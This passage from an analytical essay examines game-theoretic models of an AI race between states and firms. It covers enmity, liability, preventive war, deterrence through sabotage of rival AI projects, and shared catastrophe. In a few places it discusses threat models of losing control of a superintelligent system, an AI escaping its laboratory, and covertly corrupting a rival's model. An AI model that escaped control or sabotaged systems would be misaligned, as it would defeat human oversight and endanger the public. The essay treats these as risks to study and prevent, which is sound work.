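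Alliances could keep middle-sized powers out of the AI race more easily than they could slow the leaders, because the United States and China have no stronger ally to rely on. Middle-sized powers might still join the race, since a country that uses an ally's AI systems depends on that ally's goodwill, and it may want its own AI industry for purely economic reasons.

Staying out can be the best choice even without protection. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) studies auctions with at least three buyers, some of whom fear one rival more than another. A buyer's presence can frighten a dangerous rival into bidding high enough to win. If the first buyer stays out, the object may go to someone less harmful. Similarly, a country that started a crash programme to build advanced AI might provoke a hostile neighbour into starting one too, when both would otherwise have left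 the lead to a third country that threatened neither.

In a two-player race, a laggard can gain by leaving because the leader then has no reason to rush. In the earlier example from the racing-to-the-precipice model, where the capability gap was 0.3 and enmity was 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard's expected payoff was 0.3. If the laggard left, the leader would win at any safety level, so it would take every precaution. The risk of disaster would fall from 40 per cent to zero, and the laggard's payoff would rise to 0.5.

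This bargain works only if the leader can check that the laggard has really closed its programme. If the leader took every precaution, a laggard that had only pretended to leave could win with a safety level of just under 0.7, for an expected payoff of just under 0.7. The gain from leaving shrinks as enmity rises, and it disappears when the laggard considers the leader's victory as bad as a disaster.

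### Who pays for an accident?

Bankruptcy lets a firm leave the race, but it also lets the firm avoid paying for harm it has done. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined people and companies that cannot pay in full for the damage they are liable for. They have too little reason to be careful, because they pay nothing for harm that exceeds their assets.

Suppose a precaution costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent. The accident would do 100 points of harm, so the precaution prevents 5 points of harm on average and is worth taking. Whether a player takes it depends on how much of the harm that player would bear:

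| Who decides | Harm it would bear | Value of the precaution to it | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with assets of 20 | 20 | 1 | No |
| Firm with assets of 100 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| State with most of the harm at home | 80 | 4 | Yes |
| State with most of the harm abroad | 30 | 1.5 | No |

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this problem among real companies. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and asked whether a liability of that size would bankrupt AI developers. Bankruptcy seemed plausible for many start-ups in 2025 but very unlikely for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta. The leading start-ups are much larger now, so fewer would fail. An accident that harmed millions of people could still cost more than any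 company owns.

A firm with limited assets may still be careful, because its owners lose its future profits if it goes bankrupt. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm may take more care than is efficient if accidents are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because falling behind seems a more immediate danger to them than a rare catastrophe. A government that worries more about defeat than about accidents might reason the same way.

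When a company causes more harm than it can pay for, it can go bankrupt. The victims bear the rest of the loss, and governments often help them. A state cannot use bankruptcy to escape harm on its own territory, and a large state has no one to help it in the same way. Its government therefore has a reason for caution that a firm's owners lack, provided that it takes the risk seriously and cares about its population.

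A state can, however, leave other countries to bear the harm it does abroad. Foreign victims can rarely sue a government for its official acts. When fallout from Chernobyl reached western European countries in 1986, the Soviet Union paid them no compensation.

### When staying in lowers safety

A state that would suffer from its rival's victory has more reason to race, but the harm it would suffer from its own accidents can outweigh that reason. Take again the state for which racing was worth 4 and cost 3. If racing also adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do 30 points of harm at home, the expected harm is another 3. The total of 6 exceeds the gain of 4, so the state does better to quit. A firm that would lose nothing from its rival's victory, but had a prize of 20 instead of 10, would also gain 4 by racing. If it faced the same cost and risk but would lose only 5 in an accident,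 its expected harm would be 0.5. Its total would be 3.5, so it would stay in.

In this example, the state keeps racing only if the accident would do less than 10 points of harm at home. The calculation includes only the danger that the state itself adds. Quitting does not protect a state from its rival's accidents, so a state that expects its rival to cause a disaster anyway has less reason to hold back.

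A laggard that stays in the race makes it more dangerous only if it affects what the leader does. If the gap between leader and laggard in the racing-to-the-precipice example were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the leader could already take every precaution, and the laggard's departure would change nothing. Being unable to leave adds the most danger when the laggard is close enough to win, has no ally to protect it and cannot prove that it has stopped.

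AI races also combine the two kinds of player. Private companies build most of the leading systems, so a government that will not quit the race may rely on developers that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The government's own exposure to accidents makes the race safer only if it gets the companies to be more careful too.

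## What changes when losing may mean war or subjugation?

Fear of a rival's victory can keep a state in a race. If the state fears that victory more than a disaster, it also has less reason to care whether its own system is safe. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, fearing a rival's victory more than a disaster corresponds to an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues mentioned but did not analyse. The calculations below extend their formulas to this case.

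### When defeat seems worse than disaster

Two states with an enmity of 2 each value their own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and their rival's safe victory at −1. In this example, μ is 1.

If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the earlier formula still holds. Each chooses a safety level of 1/(2*e*), or 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 0.75. If each knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(1 + *e*), or one third of its capability. The stronger of two states has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 0.22 and the risk of disaster is 0.78.

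The formula for public capabilities needs a change. When enmity is below 1, the laggard will accept defeat if overtaking would be too risky, so the leader can keep a safety level of gap/*e*, which is more than the gap. When enmity is above 1, the laggard prefers even a certain disaster to its rival's safe victory, and will give up every precaution if that lets it win. It then has no precautions left to give up, so the leader stays ahead as long as its own safety level does not exceed the gap, however hostile the laggard is. The gap averages one third, so the risk stays at 0.67 for every enmity of 1 or more.

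| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is the safest condition only up to an enmity of 1.5, and it is the most dangerous above 3. A state that does not know the gap between itself and its rivals cannot tell when it has cut precautions enough to stay ahead, so it keeps cutting them as enmity rises.

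This is a weak argument for openness, since a two-in-three risk is still terrible. The figure also leaves out the laggard's own system, which would certainly cause a disaster if the laggard finished it without precautions. Luck also removes the limit. If Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for two equal states, 2/(*me*), also holds at enmities above 1, raising enmity from 1 to 2 halves both states' precautions.

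People have disagreed about whether defeat can be worse than disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", mentioned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, implies an enmity above 1. The physicist Arthur Compton, quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), took the opposite view. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

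### How bad would defeat be?

The case for assuming very high enmity is that one state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the reasoning, though it argues against racing. AGI could do most or all human work, including research, so the state that controlled it would pull ahead in wealth and technology, and then in military power. If AI also sped up AI research, a small lead could become overwhelming before anyone caught up.

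*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but they could still deter it with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent nuclear retaliation, which would leave its rivals defenceless. AI might make this possible by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, for example, or by producing an effective missile shield.

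The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will bring such a monopoly, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and Perry World House, 2025). He argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its adversary's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The adversary could also deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. Russia has worked on a long-range nuclear torpedo partly in response to American missile defences, which could not stop it.

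Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the stronger army, so a state that lost the AI race could still protect its most important interests.

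*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, objects that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. People who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds. His argument also applies only to states with secure nuclear forces. He accepts that AI could help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital.

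If a strategic monopoly is possible, enmity could reasonably be 1 or more. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser keeps its independence and may catch up later, its enmity is probably well below 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that losing would be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage.

Governments do not know which view is correct, and even a small chance of subjugation can change their behaviour. Suppose that enmity is 2 if the winner gains a monopoly and 0.3 if it does not. A government that puts the chance of a monopoly at 20 per cent will act on an average enmity of 0.64. For two such states, with μ at 1 and capabilities public, the 2013 formula gives a risk of disaster of 0.50, compared with 0.27 if both were sure that Fearon was right.

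### War before anyone wins

A state that expects to lose the race might attack while it still can. Because war destroys lives and resources, two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side has an incentive to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength and resolve. Another is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one.

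The following numbers illustrate his model. Two states dispute issues worth 1 a year to whoever controls them, and each year's payoff counts for 90 per cent of the previous year's, so permanent control is worth 10. One state has an even chance of winning a war now, and fighting would reduce its total payoff by 1, so war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 20 per cent. War will then be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, and its rival will have no reason to offer more than that.

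Even if the rival concedes everything for the first year, waiting is worth only 1 + (0.9 × 1) = 1.9, so the weakening state does better to attack. An equal division that both had to respect would be worth 5 to each, more than either could expect from war, but nobody can enforce it.

In general, the weakening state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its rival's chances of winning a war now and later, *c* is its own cost of fighting, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The formula applies as long as the rival's later demands stop short of everything. In the example, a state that expected to be left with nothing after the first year would still prefer to wait if war cost it more than 4.

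Powell (2006) traces several such bargaining failures to the same cause, large and rapid shifts in power. An AI breakthrough could produce an unusually large shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory, argues that a state with a decisive advantage could break its promises without punishment. Even if the leading state sincerely offered to share the benefits of superintelligence, its rivals would have little reason to rely on the offer.

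Fearon points out that a weakening state may fear the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear a future attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their Austrian ally. The worry made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it alone would have caused the war.

Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons why governments may not start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. The historical precedents are mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked it, while in the Cuban missile crisis it accepted a real risk of nuclear war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND and Perry World House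 volume, adds that China might prefer to let American companies lead and then copy their work. But he stresses that leaders act on their beliefs, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could be enough to start a war.

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because the danger of miscalculation is greatest during a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Fearon's and Powell's work suggests a reason for doubt, since a faster race shifts power more quickly even as it gives states less time to misjudge each other. Openness could reduce misunderstandings, or it could show a laggard that it has to act soon.

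### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

A state risks and loses much less through covert sabotage than through war, so sabotage is a more plausible way to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of it could deter states from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would covertly interfere with the training of its AI and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI powers already deter one another in this way because their projects are easy to damage. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

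The threat of sabotage makes a bid for dominance less attractive. Suppose a state values dominance 10 points more than mutual restraint, and a sabotaged bid would leave it 5 points worse off than restraint would. The bid is then worthwhile only if the chance of successful sabotage is below two in three.

A government would be most willing to carry out the threat if it considered defeat intolerable. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, and governments believe him, the threat is less credible but also less necessary.

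According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. Neither condition is assured. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Mueller lists ways to protect AI projects from attack, including concealment, stronger defences and duplicate facilities, each of which would make it harder for a rival to carry out its threat of sabotage. Even sensible precautions against theft could therefore undermine deterrence.

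Sabotage could also be too tempting. A government that expects its role to stay secret has little reason to fear retaliation, so it might attack even projects that threaten nobody. A state that is behind might accept retaliation in kind, because it would lose a weaker programme than the leader would.

Nuclear deterrence prevents states from using weapons they already have, while MAIM has to prevent them from building something. Governments would have to recognise a bid for dominance before it succeeded, and distinguish it from the commercial research they all want to continue. Corrupting a rival's model instead of destroying it would also be dangerous, since the rival might use it without noticing the damage.

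### Do the reasons for racing make it self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should reject the race. That case assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all thinking tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these same assumptions.

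The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that accepts the same premises will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack before it is complete. It will hold back only if it does not understand the danger, does not know about the project or thinks it can win the race itself. But a rival that accepts the premises understands the danger, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. If the rival thinks it can win, the race must be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

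The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could overpower another country's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to give that state a decisive advantage before others caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Finally, the few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their compatriots. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. This danger will not deter every government, because a ruler who expected to control the system personally might welcome the extra power.

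Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, but it would hold back if it trusted China to do the same.

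That last step assumes that the United States wants security and gains nothing from dominance itself. If it valued safe dominance at more than a ninth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, it would build at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe even if it were certain that China would hold back. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the risk of war as well would raise the threshold above a ninth.

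The paper's claim that verification can be far from perfect also depends on how bad defeat is. In its example of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine. But the payoff of 0 is only 1 less than the payoff from mutual racing, so it hardly represents subjugation.

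The table shows how much trust a state would need if racing alone still gave it 2 and holding back alone gave it less:

| Payoff from holding back alone | Payoff from mutual racing | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% |
| −20 | −9 | 58% |
| −20 | −19 | 11% |

In the second row, mutual racing gives each state an even chance of dominance or subjugation. In the third, war and accidents make racing almost as bad as subjugation, so a little trust is again enough for restraint. The argument for restraint under weak verification therefore holds only if racing is nearly as dangerous as losing, and Katzke and Futerman do not estimate either danger.

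Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage do not justify racing, because without such an advantage there is much less to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they argue that nobody can be certain of this and that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does.

### How the dangers interact

Rendall and his co-authors, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the United States could fall behind China, end up in a war or lose control of AI. They also see routes to war besides preventive attack. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI make launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war.

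The danger of being overtaken is normally a reason to race. It becomes a reason for restraint only if American racing would provoke a rival that might otherwise have held back, as Rendall and his co-authors fear.

Reducing the risk of an accident can also raise the risk of war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to improve safety. The 2013 model partly supports him. At an enmity of 1, with public capabilities, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the risk of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. But the model leaves out war, and a growing lead gives the laggard more reason to attack before it becomes helpless. Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack. He also seems to assume that Washington could afterwards pressure Beijing into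 a safety agreement, or disarm it without unacceptable harm.

Rendall and his co-authors recommend that states share methods for controlling AI even while they compete. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing similar methods for AI could make accidents less likely without giving either side a reason to attack. But sharing would not always make the race safer, because a partial improvement can lead to the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

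## Does a disaster that would hit both sides restrain them?

A failure of advanced AI could ruin both rival states at once, which would seem to give each a reason to be careful. Three models of races between two states differ on how strong that reason is. Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough shared disaster makes mutual restraint possible, provided the states trust each other. Roussel and colleagues find that it can make both hold back even without trust. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the disaster deters neither state.

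### When one reckless state is enough

In Abraham and colleagues' game, the country that finishes first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c*, the harm from catastrophe, if either accelerates.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, and a country at the baseline pace has a 30 per cent chance of beating an accelerating rival. A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 1.6 and a coordination game if it is above.

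No disaster is large enough to rule out mutual racing, because a country that follows its rival adds no further danger. But a larger disaster does reduce the amount of trust that restraint requires. A country does better at the baseline if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above 1.6/*c*:

| Shared cost, *c* | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 10% |
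| 160 | 1% |

If the harm from a disaster were a hundred times the advantage from racing, a government would hold back as long as it saw even a slim chance that the other side would too. If it saw no chance of that, it would race however terrible the disaster.

### When only the winner's care counts

Roussel and colleagues model two states that want to build superintelligence. Each chooses either to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or to "pause". A state that pauses keeps developing its system, but more slowly, and can still win. It takes every precaution, so its system is perfectly safe.

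A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, defeat is worth 0, so *C* is how much worse a disaster would be than defeat. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on luck, measured by σ. When σ is 0.2, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 68 per cent of the time.

If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an even chance of a safe victory, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If it races instead, its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 0.76.

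When the rival races, the state's expected payoff from racing too is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If the state pauses, it still wins 32 per cent of the time, and it suffers a disaster only if the rival wins and the rival's system fails. Its expected payoff is then about 0.32 − 0.10*C*, so pausing is better than racing if *C* is above about 2.16.

Two equal states therefore both race if *C* is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values, each does best by doing what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. On the enmity scale, where 1 means a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, these thresholds correspond to about 0.57 and 0.32.

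Abraham and colleagues' game has no equivalent of the upper threshold. The threshold exists because a state that pauses alone still lowers the risk of disaster, from 15 to about 10 per cent, since it may win and its system is then harmless.

The picture changes when one state is ahead. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to equal states and to a leader with an advantage of 0.2, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice:

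| Cost of disaster, *C* | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.70 to 0.76 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 0.76 to 1.57 | Trust decides | Only the laggard races |
| 1.57 to 2.16 | Trust decides | Both pause |
| Above 2.16 | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader has less need to cut precautions, so it pauses to avoid a less harmful disaster than a state level with its rival would. The laggard has more to gain from speed, since it will probably lose otherwise. When only the laggard races, it wins about 44 per cent of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is 6.6 per cent.

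These thresholds depend on how much luck affects the race. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so that speed decides the race more often, two equal states both race up to a *C* of about 1.6, and both pause even without trust only when *C* reaches nearly 9. If defeat is also less severe, with the loser keeping 30 per cent of the value of victory, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only how much luck affects which one does. Although they describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, the model therefore doesn't show that such doubt would encourage restraint.

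The 15 per cent risk is the paper's estimate, based on expert surveys. In the model, a lower risk makes racing safer but also gives a state less speed. At a 5 per cent risk, equal states race below a *C* of 1.21 and both pause above 1.70. The range between these values, where the outcome depends on trust, is much narrower than at 15 per cent.

A bigger difficulty is that a "pause" in the model doesn't stop the race. Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, but when both states in the model pause, one still wins and the superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real moratorium would postpone the prize, perhaps indefinitely, and no known precautions could guarantee safety. The formulas show that states might agree to be careful while they compete, but not whether they would agree to stop.

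### When the disaster cancels out

Tan starts with a race already under way. The first state to deploy AGI becomes the leader and pays a cost, *I*. With probability π the system works safely and creates a value of *V*, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share *S*. If the system fails, both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: π(1 − *S*)*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: π*SV* − (1 − π)*D*

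The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two payoffs. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state prefers to lead when *V* exceeds *I*/[π(1 − 2*S*)], a threshold that does not depend on *D*.

Deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only at a higher value of *V*, namely [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[π(1 − *S*)]. With *I* at 1, *S* at 0 and π at 0.5, the two values are:

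| Cost of disaster, *D* | *V* at which states race to deploy | *V* at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". In this region, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. A worse disaster widens the region but does not move the trigger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* similarly finds that firms race in a large enough market even though they can expect a loss from achieving AGI.

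Take a value of 5 and a disaster cost of 10. The leader can expect −3.5 and the follower −5, so a state that must be one or the other will lead. But if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than either. Tan uses this outcome to find the break-even value but leaves it out of the trigger. The following table includes it, on the assumption that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy:

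| | State 2 waits | State 2 deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −3.5 |
| **State 1 deploys** | −3.5, −5 | −4.25, −4.25 |

This is a coordination game. A state does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait too is above 18 per cent. If *D* is 100, a chance of about 1.5 per cent is enough. The size of the disaster therefore matters for the same reason as in Abraham and colleagues' game.

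Both states may still stop waiting if they expect the technology's value, *V*, to rise. Once *V* passes 12, a state gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited, so both will want to deploy first. If each has an even chance of being first at that point, each gets −2.5 on average, because the leader gets 0 and the follower −5. A state would rather deploy earlier, at any value above 7, where leading is worth more than −2.5. Its rival can work this out too, so both will try to deploy at 7, and each then has a reason to deploy before that. The same reasoning repeats at lower values until *V* is close to 2, where leading is no better than following.

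This argument supports Tan's trigger, but it makes the size of the disaster matter again. If *D* is 100, the chain of reasoning can begin only if the states expect *V* to reach 102. It doesn't begin for a government that thinks the technology will never be worth enough to justify the risk.

The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whichever side deploys first. In Tan's model, systems become safer with more research time, so a rival that deployed slightly later would run a lower risk. Suppose a state could raise the chance of a safe result from 50 to 51 per cent by standing aside. At a value of 5, it would lose 1.5 points and gain *D*/100 from the added safety, so it would do better to let its rival go first if *D* were above 150.

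Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. A regulator could hold the leader liable for twice *D*, so that the leader counts both sides' losses. But no state has a regulator above it, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much collateral. The states could also agree to share the prize. In the example with *D* at 10, the follower would have to receive about 45 per cent of the value to raise the race trigger to the level that is best for the two states together. With *D* at 100, the follower would need almost half.

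### Why the answers differ

The three models make different assumptions about whose care determines the risk. In Abraham and colleagues' game, haste on either side brings on the full danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model only the winner's care counts, and in Tan's comparison of leading with following, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the state does not. One state's caution therefore achieves very different things:

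| Model | Effect of caution if the rival holds back | Effect of caution if the rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Removes all the added risk | None |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Cuts the risk from 10% to 0 | Cuts the risk from 15% to 10% |
| Tan, with π at 0.5 | Cuts the risk from 50% to 0 (left out of the trigger) | None |

A worse disaster makes a given reduction in risk more valuable, but if caution does not reduce the risk at all, a disaster ten times as bad gives a state no more reason to be careful. In all the models, then, a worse disaster does not restrain a state that is certain its rival will go ahead and knows that its own care cannot change the result, though the models differ on whether real states are in that position.

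The best assumption depends on the kind of accident. If a dangerous system could escape from any laboratory that trained one carelessly, haste on either side would be enough to cause a disaster. If the first superintelligence could stop all later ones, only the winner's care would matter. Tan's case requires a rival that is ready to deploy immediately, so it fits the last weeks of a close race better than the early years.

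Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on what a state expects its rival to do. He argues that a worse nuclear war does deter a first strike, and gives a formula for the value at which an attack would be worthwhile. When *S* is 0, this formula is the same as his break-even formula for AI. The only difference between the two cases is that a state gets peace if it refrains from a nuclear strike, but gets its rival's AGI if it refrains from deploying its own. But a government convinced that its enemy was about to launch would not expect peace either.

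Tan defends his assumption by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race in progress. But a rival with the same payoffs would also prefer that both sides wait, so Tan needs to explain why it is determined to go ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side can respond to the other, and a high enough risk rules out racing forever. If one firm pauses, its rival is left in front and has a reason to stop too, because any further advance would add to the danger. A firm can rely on this reaction without any agreement. States might be less willing to pause first, since the one that did would be behind for some time.

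Habit may partly explain why rivals race even when a disaster would hit both. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares developers of AI systems that design better successors to two tenants sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Both are used to lighting small candles, which never did any harm, but now only large candles are on sale. Neither would light one if the other abstained. But each expects the other to carry on as before, and abstaining alone wouldn't help because one large candle could burn the house down. Conitzer thinks developers could similarly drift into a dangerous race because they are used to everyone pushing ahead with safer systems. If that is right, announcing that the old expectations no longer apply might help a lot, because both sides would prefer to stop.

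### When each side adds its own danger

In the burning house example, a second candle does no further damage. Conitzer also works out the case in which each project adds its own danger. A player gains 1 by starting a project, which does expected harm of *r* to each side. If both players start one, each suffers expected harm of 2*r*.

A player then gains 1 − *r* by starting, whatever the other does. If *r* is below 0.5, both are better off when both start than when neither does. If *r* is between 0.5 and 1, each still starts, but both would prefer that neither had, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *r* is above 1, neither starts, even without trust, because each would lose more than it gained by starting.

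Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere between the two cases. The table extends his game to a second project that adds half as much harm as the first:

| Harm added by the second project | Racing benefits both | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Neither races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *r* below 1 | Never | *r* above 1 | Never |
| Half as much | *r* below 0.67 | *r* from 0.67 to 1 | *r* from 1 to 2 | *r* above 2 |
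| As much | *r* below 0.5 | *r* from 0.5 to 1 | Never | *r* above 1 |

With the same change to Abraham and colleagues' game, mutual racing would stop being an equilibrium if a second reckless country added enough danger. Both countries could then hold back even if they distrusted each other.

How much a second project adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on how likely each project is to cause one and whether both would fail for the same reason. Suppose each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. The second project then nearly doubles the total risk, to 19 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the second raises the total by only a tenth, to 99 per cent. The second adds no risk if both would fail for the same reason, for instance because nobody can control such systems.

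Conitzer's projects harm both sides equally, but a state is restrained only by the harm that it suffers itself. Suppose a state that races alone takes 2 points of expected prize from its rival, and these gains cancel out if both race. Each reckless project does 5 points of expected harm in total, some at home and the rest in the rival's country:

| Share of the harm at home | Harm to the racing state from its own project | Does it race? |
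|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | No |
| 50% | 2.5 | No |
| 30% | 1.5 | Yes |

In the last row, each state gains half a point by racing, whatever the other does. When both race, each loses 5 points, 3.5 of them because of the rival's project. The prospect of a disaster that would hit both sides does not by itself stop them from racing. If the harm each project does at home stayed at 1.5 points and the harm it does abroad doubled, both states would still race and would end up worse off.

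Whether a shared danger restrains a government therefore depends partly on the kind of system. A fault in the AI that runs a country's power grid would do most of its harm at home, so the government has good reason to test that AI. An autonomous weapon that malfunctioned near a rival's border might do most of its harm on the other side. Abraham and colleagues also note that one country may be better able than another to push risks abroad, in which case the same technology could restrain only one of them.

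Each player counts only its own loss, even when a catastrophe would destroy everyone's prospects. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. The cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Two competing laboratories require a reduction of 0.0025 if they decide together, but 0.005 if they decide separately, even when finishing first brings no special reward. Competition for a large prize raises the requirement to 0.05.

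On these figures, the prize encourages haste far more than neglect of the other side's losses does. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at a speed he had assumed, so the prize's large role partly reflects that assumption. For states, the doubling from 0.0025 to 0.005 is the more useful result, because it follows simply from having two players that each ignore the other's loss.

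### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Several writers reject the usual description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, and Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that even a purely selfish competitor does not clearly benefit from going fast. A simple game shows how much this argument can establish.

Suppose that the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W* if there is no disaster, and that each side loses *D* if there is one. The system causes a disaster with probability *p*, whichever side builds it. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If its rival holds back, a state's expected payoff from building is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative if *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*).

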